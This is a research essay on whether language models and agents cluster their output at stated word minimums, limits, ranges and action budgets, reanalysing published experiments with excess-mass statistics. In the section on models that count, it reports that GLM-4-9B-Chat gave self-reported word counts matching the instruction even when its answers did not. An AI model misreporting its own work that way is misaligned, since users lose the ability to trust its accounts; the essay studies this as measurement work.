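The share of answers below 500 words fell by 28 points for both models. For model A, that drop is larger than the increase in the window, and the share of long answers also rose. Apparently the short answers grew, some to just over 500 words and others well beyond. For model B, the drop accounts for only half of the 56-point increase in the window. The other half came from answers that would have had 525 words or more, so the minimum made some of B's answers shorter.

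These are net flows, because nobody can observe how long a particular answer would have been without the minimum. This hardly matters for model B, whose share of long answers fell by 28 points, so at least that many must have become shorter. For model A, though, the table can't show which answers moved into the window. It would look the same if all of the missing short answers had lengthened past the window to 600 words and 12 points' worth of long answers had shortened into it.

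To conclude that only B was drawn down, we have to assume that if one answer would have been longer than another without the minimum, it is still at least as long with it. Slack tasks let us check this assumption. If all of a task's answers run well past 524 words without a minimum, there are no short answers to lengthen, so any answers that fall in the window when the minimum is given would almost certainly have been longer without it.

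If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the excess mass would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}},$$

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares in the window with and without the minimum, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of runs. With 1,000 runs in each group, this gives 1.3 points for A and 1.7 points for B. A's excess is therefore 12 points with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 15, and B's is 56 with an interval of roughly 53 to 59.

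The figures in bin widths are much less precise. Their standard errors are about 0.7 for A's figure of 3 and 2.4 for B's figure of 14, because the calculation divides by a share estimated from only 40 answers. Percentage points are safer to report, and extra runs without a number are the best way to make the bin-width figures more precise.

The runs aren't independent, because answers to the same task resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of ten for each of 100 tasks, and the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.3. The variance of a share is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the standard error nearly doubles and A's rises to about 2.5 points. Using the same tasks with and without the minimum recovers some of the lost precision, since part of the difference between tasks cancels out. The simplest correct method is to calculate the excess mass for each task,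 take the average, and base the standard error on how much the excess mass varies across tasks.

Zhan and colleagues found that the "avoid" phrasing caused a 20.5-point drop, with a 95% interval of 17.8 to 23.1 points when they resampled only the tasks. When they also resampled the models and the companies behind them, the interval widened to 12.9 to 29.0 points. The narrower interval is suitable for claims about those eleven models, but anyone making a claim about language models in general needs at least the wider one.

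### Round numbers and small counts

Models may produce some amounts more often without being told to, such as lists of ten items. Subtracting the results of runs without a stated number removes this preference, because it is present in both sets of runs. But subtraction can't show whether a model responds more strongly to a stated 500 than to a stated 487, so the test needs both round and non-round thresholds.

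A 25-word window that starts at the stated minimum of 487 words ends at 511, so it includes 500. A cluster in that window could mean that the model stopped soon after reaching the minimum, or that it rounded the request up and aimed for 500. Splitting the window into 487–499 and 500–511 distinguishes these explanations if the model can hit a target length to within a dozen words. If it can't, small counts would make a better test, such as comparing "at least seven sources" with "at least ten".

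Some numbers are also round in ways that a researcher might miss. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requested ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, all powers of two. Few people would call 512 round, but it is common in computing and so, presumably, in the text that models learn from.

When the test counts searches or list items, each whole number is its own bin. The excess mass is the share of runs at exactly the stated number, minus the share at that number when the prompt doesn't mention it. In Barali and Paudel's list experiment, the share rose from 5.6% to 35.5%, an excess of 29.9 percentage points, or 5.3 times the 5.6% baseline. Such multiples become very unstable when hardly any runs would reach the number naturally, which is another reason to prefer percentage points.

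### Different ways of counting words

Zhan and colleagues counted all visible text in the answer, treating anything between spaces or line breaks as a word. Under this rule, "well-known" is one word, and so is a dash at the start of a bulleted line. In an answer with 20 bullet points, the dashes alone add 20 words, which is most of the width of a 25-word window. Another program might ignore the dashes and count "well-known" as two words. Programs might also differ on whether to count headings. Counting words is harder still in some languages, and for prompts in Chinese, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues counted characters instead.

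A spike should be sharpest under the rule closest to the one the model has learned, so a spike that moves or blurs under another rule is no cause for suspicion. Trying many rules and reporting only the one that produced a spike would make the result suspect. The best protection against this is to choose one rule beforehand, keep the full text of every answer, and also publish the results under a second rule.

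### Answers that the software cuts short

In one part of *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, the prompt requested 15 tokens and the software cut off any answer that reached 20. The answers averaged 19.8 tokens, and 99% of them were over 15. Nearly every answer had reached the 20-token limit, which on a chart would look like a tight cluster slightly above the requested length.

A token ceiling is a worse problem if it changes along with the instruction. Ghiasvand and colleagues allowed 200 tokens when they asked for 50–150 words, 160 tokens for 30–60 words and 130 tokens for 20–45 words. That was reasonable for comparing models' critiques with human ones, but in a bunching test it would change two things at once.

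Their ceiling of 512 tokens for critiques requested without a length limit may also have been too low to measure how much the models naturally write. Many words take more than one token, so 512 tokens usually hold fewer than 512 words. One of their larger models, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 377 words with minimal instructions, so the ceiling may have cut off some of its longest critiques.

The ceiling should therefore be the same for every instruction and far above any length the model is likely to reach. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues set theirs at 65,536 tokens, or at the model's maximum if that was lower.

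Researchers should also save the code the provider returns with each answer to indicate why the model stopped writing. Zhan and colleagues found that two Gemini models wrote about three words whether the prompt called for 8 or 12. They hadn't saved these codes or the raw responses, so they couldn't rule out a fault in how their software extracted the text. They left both models out of the main comparisons.

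### Models that can count

Most models have to estimate the length of what they write, but some can check it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning and found that the model would draft an answer, count the words and revise the draft if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with short answers and failed with long ones. An agent that can run code can check length more easily by saving its draft to a file and having a program count the words.

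Accurate counting makes a spike sharper even if the model aims for the number no more than before. If two models both try to stop just after 500 words, the one with a counting tool might put nearly all of its answers between 500 and 510, while the other spreads them from 430 to 580. A new model that bunches more than its predecessor may therefore only be counting better. The test is worth running both with and without tools, and the "exactly 500" version gives each setup its own benchmark.

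The test should count the words in each answer rather than rely on the model's own count. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked GLM-4-9B-Chat how many words it had written, it gave counts that matched the instruction even when its answers did not. Self-reports like these would produce a perfect spike at the requested number, regardless of the answers' actual lengths.

### Published outputs that could be re-analysed

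Part of the test needs no new model runs, because a few research groups have released the full text of their models' answers. But none of their datasets covers the whole design.

| Dataset | Thresholds | Runs without a number | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan | limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words | yes | binding and slack limits |
| Trienes and colleagues | summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words | no | how accurately models hit a requested length |
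| Zhan and colleagues | exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words; a range of 8–12 words | no | which end of a range attracts answers |

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's data are the best place to start. They released 6,645 responses from eight models, and their prompts with and without a limit are identical except for the sentence "Write no more than [N] words". The individual responses could reveal a cluster that the published averages can't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, averaged 422 words with no limit and 881 words with a limit of 1,000. The second average could come from many answers just below 1,000 or from a broad spread unrelated to that number.

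The sample is small for this purpose. Each model gave about 140 responses under each limit, so the difference between two shares of around 10% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, even before allowing for clustering by question. All the limits are round numbers, and there are no minimums.

Trienes and colleagues released five summaries of each document at each length, from up to 13 models. Every prompt requested a length, so the data don't show how much the models write when no length is requested, but they could show how wide the window needs to be for each model. Re-analyzing Zhan and colleagues' data could show whether answers to the 8–12 word instruction pile up at 8, at 12 or in the middle. Their 100 tasks are so short that running them again without a number in the instruction would cost very little, at least for the models still available.

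The prompts from *LIFEBENCH* come closest to the full design, because they combine "at least", "at most" and "equal to" with all ten lengths on 360 tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues published the prompts and their code, but it isn't clear whether they published the models' answers. A researcher may have to rerun the prompts, and would in any case need to add a version of each task with no number.

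## Experiments on the length of written answers

Three studies have varied the length that a prompt asks for and measured the length of the answers. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested limits, Ghiasvand and colleagues tested ranges, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested exact lengths, limits and minimums. None was designed to test for bunching, and they mostly report averages and compliance scores. But from some of those figures we can calculate where the answers must have been, or can't have been.

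### Tight limits

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used limits to find out which arguments a model keeps when it has little room. Their prompt put the question first, then the sentence setting the limit, then four fixed instructions (write at a ninth-grade level, don't mention the prompt, avoid the first person, leave out a title). Each model answered each of the 28 questions five times under every condition, with these average lengths in words:

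| Model | No limit | At most 50 | At most 100 | At most 150 | At most 200 | At most 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 94 | 141 | 190 | 881 |
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 96 | 142 | 190 | 732 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 92 | 140 | 185 | 504 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 44 | 92 | 133 | 168 | 587 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 43 | 86 | 126 | 163 | 571 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 88 | 120 | 146 | 612 |
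| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 83 | 117 | 143 | 442 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 63 | 88 | 107 | 280 |

Every average is below its limit, but individual answers may have exceeded it. The study measures compliance by dividing the average length by the limit, so a model that wrote 30 words half the time and 60 words the other half would score 0.9 under a limit of 50, even though half its answers were too long.

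If few answers broke the limit, the averages imply some clustering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190 words under the 200-word limit. If no answers went over, at least about three quarters must have been between about 160 and 200 words, because a larger share of shorter answers would have pulled the average below 190. Without a limit, the model averages 422 words, so it would presumably write few answers that short. This is very likely bunching in a wide window below the limit, but the limit made the model write less than it otherwise would, so obedience is enough to explain it.

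The models near the bottom of the table shortened their answers more than the 200-word limit required. Gemma 4 31B went from 317 words to 143, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 393 to 146, so both ended up about 55 words below the limit. They may have been leaving a safety margin, or they may have treated a low limit as a request for a brief answer. In either case, a researcher who looked only at the last 25 words before the limit could find very few answers there, even though the limit had cut their length by more than half.

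### Generous limits

Grok 4's answers averaged 181 words with no limit. A 200-word limit lowered the average to 107, even though the average answer was already short enough. Some of the answers written without a limit must have exceeded 200 words, but trimming only those could hardly have lowered the average that far unless the lengths varied enormously. A 1,000-word limit, also above 181 words, raised the average to 280.

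Grok 4's average answer length rises steadily with the word limit, from 36 words to 280, while the fraction of the allowance that it uses falls from 72% to 28%. If the model treated the number purely as a boundary, the limits should have had little effect on length. If it treated the number as a target, its answers under the 200-word limit should have stayed near 200 words. The model seems to scale its answers to the number, which doesn't require them to bunch at any particular length.

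The averages under the 1,000-word limit don't show whether answers clustered just below 1,000 words, but another part of the study nearly rules this out for most of the models. To compare how many arguments the models covered at equal lengths, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan sorted the answers from all conditions into bins by actual word count. Six of the eight models had no answers between 700 and 1,000 words, and Grok 4 had none between 500 and 700 either. The bins stop at 1,000 words, so a few answers may have exceeded the limit.

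For those six models, a generous limit made the average answer 39–88% longer but caused no bunching at the limit. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3 wrote answers in the 700–1,000 bin, so only they could have bunched near the top of it.

It is harder to say what the models were responding to. The study has only one limit that was generous for all of them, so it can't separate the effect of the number 1,000 from the effect of mentioning length at all. Any generous allowance might simply suggest that the user wants a full essay. (The word "essay" isn't responsible, since it appears in the prompt with and without a limit.)

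### Ranges

A word range sets both a minimum and a maximum. Ghiasvand and colleagues took 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism, and had each model write three critiques of every photo. The main version of the prompt cast the model as an experienced photographer and ended, "Provide a focused critique in 50–150 words. Be specific and constructive." Forum members, who had no such instruction, averaged 54 words.

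Only the upper limit of the range constrained the length of answers, at least for the models that were also run without a length instruction. The cleanest comparison is between two prompts that both listed aspects to cover, such as composition and lighting, and differed mainly in whether they stated a range. Adding "in 50–150 words" reduced Gemma 4 31B's average from 376 words to 125, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 397 to 135.

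Ghiasvand and colleagues describe the models as settling near the upper bound, which is fair in comparison with the human average but overstates the bunching at 150 words. The best evidence comes from three models that kept to the range essentially every time, so the software's 200-token cut-off never affected them. The middle of the range is 100 words, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 101, GPT-5.5 averaged 116 and Gemma averaged 122. Each model wrote 3,681 critiques. The longest was 141 words for GPT-5.5 and 142 for Gemma, so any cluster was inside the range rather than at its upper end.

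At the other extreme, LLaVA-1.6 averaged 150.1 words, but this match with the limit was a coincidence, not bunching. The software cut most of the model's critiques short, and only half of its critiques were within the range.

Changing the numbers moved the answers. The researchers repeated the main prompt with two lower ranges, and seven models ran all three versions:

| Model | 50–150 words | 30–60 words | 20–45 words |
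|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 122 | 49 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 119 | 48 | 40 |
| InternVL3-8B | 129 | 58 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 151 | 58 | 44 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 112 | 59 | 52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 143 | 78 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 150 | 118 | 97 |

Gemma's average is between 65% and 72% of the way up each range, so it seems to write to about two thirds of the way up whatever range it is given. Llama-3.2-11B is a better candidate for bunching at the upper end, since it averaged 58 words when the upper limit was 60 and 44 when it was 45. But an average so close to the limit could also come from widely varying lengths, with many critiques over the limit, as happened with LLaVA-1.6.

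Where an answer falls in the range also depends on what else the prompt asks for. When the prompt asked for three critiques in a single reply, each still 50–150 words and each from a different angle, Gemma's average dropped from 125 words to 100 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 135 to 99. Asking the models to cover a list of aspects had the opposite effect. InternVL3-8B's average rose from 129 words to 154, past the top of the range, and the share of its critiques that complied fell from 87% to 34%. Across the seven models that ran with and without the list, average compliance fell from 74% to 63%. The amount there is to say apparently affects length along with the stated range, so an experiment on bunching should keep the content of the task fixed.

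Few critiques were close to the 50-word minimum. In the main version, none was shorter than that, and every model's average was at least 100 words. This is evidence against the idea that models do only as much as a minimum requires, but it is weak because the sentence that gave the minimum also gave an upper limit, and the models may have been guided by the higher number.

### Exact lengths, and what a compliance score hides

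The largest of the three studies is also the oldest. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 26 models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models comply. The study is still worth examining closely because it covers minimum lengths.

The tasks were 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of long documents, half of them in English and half in Chinese. Every task ended with a sentence such as "Your answer must be at least 512 words long". Each task appeared with every combination of ten lengths and three wordings, so each model received 10,800 prompts.

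The scoring starts from the relative deviation

$$d = \frac{\text{actual length} - \text{stated length}}{\text{stated length}},$$

so an answer 10% short has a d of −0.1. Under "equal to", the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d}, & d < 0, \\ 100\,e^{-2d}, & d \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalized short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra text more easily than add missing text. Under "at least", answers that are too short are still scored by the first line, but every answer with d ≥ 0 scores 100. Under "at most", every answer below the limit scores 100, and longer ones are scored by the second line.

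Like other compliance scores, this one can't show bunching at a minimum or a limit. If the minimum is 512 words, answers of 512, 700 and 3,000 words all score 100. The accompanying tables of average deviation can't show bunching either, because they count every compliant answer as a deviation of zero.

The scores for exact lengths are more revealing, because every miss lowers them. When the prompt asked for exactly 16 words, o3-mini averaged 96.7. An answer of 17 words, the least penalized miss, scores 88.2. If more than 28% of the answers had missed, the average would have been below 96.7, so at least 72% were exactly 16 words long. The answers therefore clustered very tightly at 16, but this shows only that the model could hit a small word count when told to.

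Accuracy was much worse at lengths closer to ordinary use. Asked for exactly 512 words, o3-mini missed by 6% on average, or about 31 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by 9% and GPT-4o by 20%, or about 100 words. GPT-4o mostly wrote too much, since its average score was 66.5 and an answer 20% short would have scored only 37. If it had treated "at least 512" as an exact target, its answers might have clustered closer to 600 words than to 512. A search for excess mass in a narrow window starting at 512 could have missed that cluster completely.

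Comparing the score with the average deviation can also show how a model fails. With a limit of 16 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode scored 84.7, and its answers exceeded the limit by 69% on average. If every answer had been 69% too long, the score would have been about 25. Most of the answers must have complied or come close, while a few ran far past the limit, so the average length would describe hardly any of them.

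### Whether models know how much they have written

To write to a stated length, a model needs some sense of how much it has already written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking each model to report its word count at the end of its answer, then comparing that with the real count. In the examples they present, the reported counts erred toward the length stated in the prompt. The models wrote too much when the stated length was short and reported fewer words than they had written, while for long stated lengths they wrote too little and reported more.

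Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that GLM-4-9B-Chat, whose counts repeated the requested number, assumed it had complied. For the other models, the prompt may have shifted a real but rough estimate towards that number. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities very well, because the requested number was in each model's context when it reported its count. A cleaner test would be to ask for a count of the same text in a new conversation, without the original instruction.

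A model could also stop based on a usable internal signal of length and still give an inaccurate count when asked at the end. But for these models, the errors in the lengths of the answers themselves are large enough to have blurred any spike at a few hundred words.

How precisely models hit a stated length also depends on the task. In a separate test, the researchers gave models the same document cut to under 1,000 words, 1,000–5,000 words or over 5,000 words, and asked for a continuation of a stated length. Twenty-one of the 26 models followed the length instruction less well as the input grew. Most models also exceeded the stated length when writing in Chinese. Pooling results across languages and tasks could therefore obscure bunching that is clear within each one.

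### Long and short minimums

Long minimums exposed the point at which many of these models stopped regardless of the instruction. The reported shortfalls make it possible to work out an average length in which any answer above the minimum counts as exactly the minimum. For instance, GPT-4o's average shortfall was 32% when the minimum was 2,048 words, which gives 0.68 × 2,048, or about 1,390 words. The same calculation for several models gives:

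| Model | At least 2,048 | At least 4,096 | At least 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,390 | 1,430 | 1,390 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,520 | 1,600 | 1,390 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 1,060 | 1,190 | 1,310 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 1,860 | 3,770 | 6,310 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,950 | 3,650 | 5,980 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,050 | 3,970 | 7,050 |
| o3-mini | 2,030 | 4,010 | 7,210 |

Quadrupling the stated minimum did not lengthen GPT-4o's answers, which averaged around 1,400 words at every minimum. Answers can't bunch at a minimum that the model can't reach. These averages may also combine very different answers, because more of the models' outputs ended early or were refusals once the stated length passed 4,096 words. At 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of cases on average.

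Training can greatly increase the length at which a model stops writing. LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a version of GLM-4-9B trained to write long texts, wrote nearly five times as much as the original when asked for at least 8,192 words, so model size did not explain the original's shorter answers. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words (or fewer, for models with a smaller maximum output), most models stopped far below their token limits, so the limits were not what stopped them. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length even in the longest tenth of their outputs.

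The last three models in the table did respond to the minimum, and one of them, o3-mini, evidently treated a minimum differently from an exact target. Its average shortfall was 12% when the prompt asked for at least 8,192 words, but its average miss was 66% when the prompt asked for exactly 8,192, even though an answer of 8,192 words would have satisfied both instructions. This is one model at one extreme length, where early stopping was common, so it is weak evidence about a minimum of a few hundred words.

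At that more ordinary length, nearly all the models complied. Every model scored above 94 for a minimum of 256 words, and 23 of the 26 scored above 90 for a minimum of 512. The study had no prompts without a number, so it isn't clear how many models wrote more because of the minimum. The scores also don't measure how far past 512 words the answers went.

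## Experiments on searches, steps and other counted work

Searches are better than words for testing whether agents bunch at a threshold, because miscounting should obscure any bunching much less. An agent makes a handful of searches instead of writing hundreds of words, and software can report after each search how many remain. Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, on agents whose search tool had stopped working.

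### Searching a source that has failed

Zhang and colleagues used questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with its own set of ten paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. The software allowed eight actions, enough to answer a question even after several failed searches.

The researchers broke the tool by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' collections. In some runs the tool never worked. In others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, or failed only from the third result onwards. An agent that gives up at the first bad result will therefore sometimes abandon a tool that was about to recover.

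The agents recognised the bad results. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the result was useful, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the agent. Every model they asked called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time.

The basic prompt mentioned neither the limit nor the scoring. A second version added permission to answer from memory. The budget version kept that permission and added the limit of eight actions, a warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong, and a running count of the actions left. The second version is therefore a better comparison for the budget version than the basic prompt is, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the number eight.

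### Telling evidence from the clock

Agents tend to answer late both when their source keeps returning useless results and when they are running out of actions. Zhang and colleagues separated these two explanations by comparing decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs, and so has the same number of actions left in both. In the first run it judged all five useless, and in the second it judged the second result useful and the last three useless. If useless results make the agent stop, it should be more likely to answer in the first run, whereas if only the number of actions left matters, it should be equally likely to answer in either.

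After t results, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{all } t \text{ useless}) - \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

The time-matched contrast, Δ, is a weighted average of these differences for t from 3 to 6. It leaves out the final action, which is the agent's last chance to answer regardless of the evidence. A negative value means the agent answers more readily when it has found something useful.

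With a stated budget, Δ was −0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for Qwen3-8B. When the software made the agent answer after five useless results in a row, Δ was at least +0.33 for each model. So when these small models answered before the deadline, it was not because useless results had built up.

### Moving the deadline

Most of their answers came at the deadline itself. This table covers the runs in which the tool never worked, with 300 questions in each condition.

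| Model | Actions allowed | Answered, no budget stated | Median action | Answered, budget stated | Median action | Share of those on the last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 156 | 2 | 175 | 8 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 158 | 2 | 232 | 16 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 215 | 8 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 16 | 13 | 183 | 16 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 8 | 3 | 235 | 8 | 51% |
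| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 13 | 5 | 198 | 16 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 34 | 6 | 298 | 6 | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | not run | not run | 300 | 7 | 1% |

With a stated budget of eight actions, between 40% and 57% of all runs by the small models ended in an answer on the eighth action, depending on the model. With no stated budget, at most one run in 300 did. The excess mass at eight actions is therefore about 39 to 56 percentage points. The same calculation at sixteen actions gives about 37 to 57 points.

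Doubling the budget is the strongest part of the experiment, because the questions, the broken tool and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The median answer moved to exactly the sixteenth action. If the agents had stopped because they ran out of ideas after about eight actions, they would have stopped near the eighth again. The software's own cut-off also moved, but that can't explain the shift, because agents with no stated budget almost never answered on their sixteenth action. The extra searching didn't meaningfully improve success, which went from 9.0% to 9.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.7% to 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.3% to 18.3% for Qwen3-8B.

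The cluster also appeared on a different task, where the agents checked factual claims against a source that had failed. On this task, the three small models gave 69–96% of their answers on the last action.

On about half of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B did not need all of its allowed actions. With no budget stated, it answered 156 of the 300, usually on its second action. With a stated budget of eight actions, it gave only about 44 answers before the last action. So on at least 112 questions that it had answered early without a stated budget, it now either answered on the last action or ran out of actions.

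Qwen2.5-7B probably changed its behaviour because it was told that it had several actions left. Permission to answer from memory doesn't explain the change. Across all the runs with failures, the model answered after one or two bad results 34% of the time under the basic prompt, 32% with permission and 4% with the budget. The warning about unanswered questions is also unlikely to have made it wait. This is some of the best evidence that a limit can lead an agent to do more work, though it comes from one small model.

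### Why a deadline is an unusual limit

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an agent that uses all eight actions without answering scores nothing, whereas a word limit only penalises writing too much. When the prompt didn't state the budget, Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 of 300 questions and made 7.9 tool calls on average. When the prompt stated it, the model answered 215 and averaged 7.0 calls. The amount of work barely changed, but the agent now used its last action to answer. The number of actions taken would bunch at eight in both conditions, but answers would bunch there only when the prompt stated the budget.

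There was also no penalty for waiting. When an agent can search again without penalty and the source might recover, it has little reason to answer before its last action. The payoffs alone could therefore produce a cluster at the deadline, much as a notch in a tax schedule does.

One version of the prompt kept the limit of eight but deducted 0.05 points for each search or lookup, with 1 point for a correct answer. The small models' median answer still came on the eighth and last action, as did 53–86% of their answers. The lack of a penalty for searching is therefore not enough to explain the cluster.

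### Larger models

Qwen3-32B's answers, by contrast, did not cluster at the limit. Zhang and colleagues ran it with the basic, permission, budget and price prompts, and with both budgets. When told it had eight actions, it answered nearly every question, typically on the sixth action, and gave only 4% of its answers on the eighth. Doubling the budget moved its median answer by one step. It still made 46% more tool calls, with no gain in success, so the number did affect how long it searched.

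At any given step, the model was as likely to answer after finding only useless results as after finding something useful (the time-matched contrast was 0.00). This is evidence against satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, as the explanation for these earlier stops, although they look like it.

In a reasoning mode, where the model thinks at length before each action, Qwen3-32B usually answered on the third action whether or not the prompt stated a budget. Stating a budget still seems to have made it answer sooner. When the tool began returning real results after two bad ones, the model answered before seeing any of them on 77% of questions with a stated budget and 47% without one.

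The Claude results provide little evidence about bunching. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested on only 100 questions and was never told a budget. When the tool never worked, it answered 69 of the 100 unprompted, and it was the only model whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told the limit only in the prompt that also put a price on searching, which was tested on 200 questions. With that prompt and a broken tool, it answered 98.5% of the questions, at a median of the seventh action, one short of the limit. The price may have caused it to stop there.

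The sharp cluster therefore belongs to three small open-weight models, and the one larger model that received the same budgets didn't share it.

### Does a displayed budget save work or use it up?

Agents rarely face a permanently broken tool, which gives them nothing to find. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a "Budget Tracker" on tasks with working tools. The tracker is a note after each tool result that lists the calls used and the calls left. The software enforced the same limit whether or not the agent saw the note.

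| Task and model | Limit on calls | Mean calls, budget hidden | Mean calls, budget shown | Success, hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 searches | 7.87 | 8.48 | 10.3% → 12.8% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 6.29 | 5.38 | 47.8% → 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6.59 | 6.66 | 59.0% → 61.4% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 6.59 | 6.82 | 59.0% → 63.2% |
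| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 36.8% → 55.4% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 63.0% → 70.0% |

Showing agents their budget made little difference to how much of it they used. With the same limit of 10, the agent that saw its budget searched slightly more than the one that did not. Liu and colleagues report that the tracker cut web searches by 40%, but they compared an agent that saw a limit of 10 with one that had a hidden limit of 100.

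The customer service results are the most useful for studying bunching, because the limits of 30 and 50 calls were far above what the agents normally used. With a visible budget of 50, they averaged 6.82 calls. Even if all the other runs had used none, fewer than one run in seven could have reached 50. Agents therefore did not generally use up a generous budget, even though the tracker included a note to "make the best use of the available resources".

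In software repair, showing agents their limit of 50 calls raised the success rate by 18.6 percentage points and barely changed the average number of calls. Agents that could see the limit coming may have submitted their work before the software stopped them, much as Zhang and colleagues' agents began to answer on their last action, but the average number of calls can't confirm this.

The tracker also recommended three to five queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single query once less than 30% was left. Any change in behaviour could come from this advice instead of the numbers.

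Adding any text to a prompt can also affect results. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a coding model repair small buggy programs and ended each run at a cap of about 1,500 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. Some prompts stated the cap, some contained an unrelated sentence of similar length, and some had neither. The model solved 57.9% of the tasks when the prompt stated the cap, 60.7% with the unrelated sentence and 53.5% with neither, and used an average of 609, 602 and 630 tokens. Stating the cap therefore seems to help compared with adding nothing, but not compared with adding an unrelated sentence. Liu and colleagues had no such control, so part of their tracker's benefit may be unrelated to budgets.

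Nabi and colleagues' experiment is a weaker test of bunching. The model wrote a whole program on each turn and had little control over when the run ended, so it had few ways to aim for the stated number. Nabi and colleagues also point out that an agent can count its remaining actions exactly, but not its remaining tokens. When they stated the cap without enforcing it, 121 of 544 runs reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 when the prompt stated no budget.

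Models also often exceeded their budgets in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.5 models everyday personal tasks in simulated apps and showed them their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before any extra training, the nine-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

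Lamb and colleagues then trained some of the models with penalties for overspending. These models used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. The number of app calls depended mainly on task difficulty and hardly changed with the budget. The models made more calls per step when the step budget was tight, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5–1.6 with 32. An agent can therefore respond to a limit on one kind of unit, such as steps, by changing how much it does in each, and a bunching study that counted only steps would miss this.

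These results suggest that a stated budget matters most when the task gives the agent no other reason to stop. A customer service task is finished once the agent has dealt with the request, so a larger budget makes little difference. With a broken search tool, the small models had no sign that the work was done, and they searched until the deadline. But the studies used different models and prompts, and no experiment has varied how clear the stopping point is while keeping the budget fixed.

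Poor forecasts may add to the problem. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents at work, then asked the same models at each recorded step how much more budget the task would need. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated on all four kinds of task. On runs that failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget. An agent that always expects to finish soon has little reason to stop early, so it could reach its limit without treating it as a target.

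Reaching a limit can also mean that the agent failed to plan for it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a stated budget of five million tokens to turn a language model's abilities into a cheaper program. The software stopped 21 of 60 runs at the limit before the agents said they were finished. On a chart, those runs would form a spike at five million tokens even though the agents had not chosen to stop there.

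### Minimum counts

There is much less evidence on minimums. The best is still Barali and Paudel's finding that stating a minimum made lists of exactly that length about six times as common.

Products differ greatly in how many sources they cite when no number is requested. *Sources of Truth* (2026) put mental health questions to three AI services and counted the citations in their English answers. ChatGPT averaged 27.3, Google's AI Overview 13.4 and Perplexity 9.2. ChatGPT would therefore usually meet a request for at least ten sources without changing its behavior, while Perplexity would often have to add some.

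As with length, mentioning sources can change how many a model cites, even when the prompt gives no number. Adding "List your Sources" raised ChatGPT's average to 37.2 citations and changed the other two averages by about one. The comparison prompt for "cite at least ten sources" should therefore ask for sources without saying how many.
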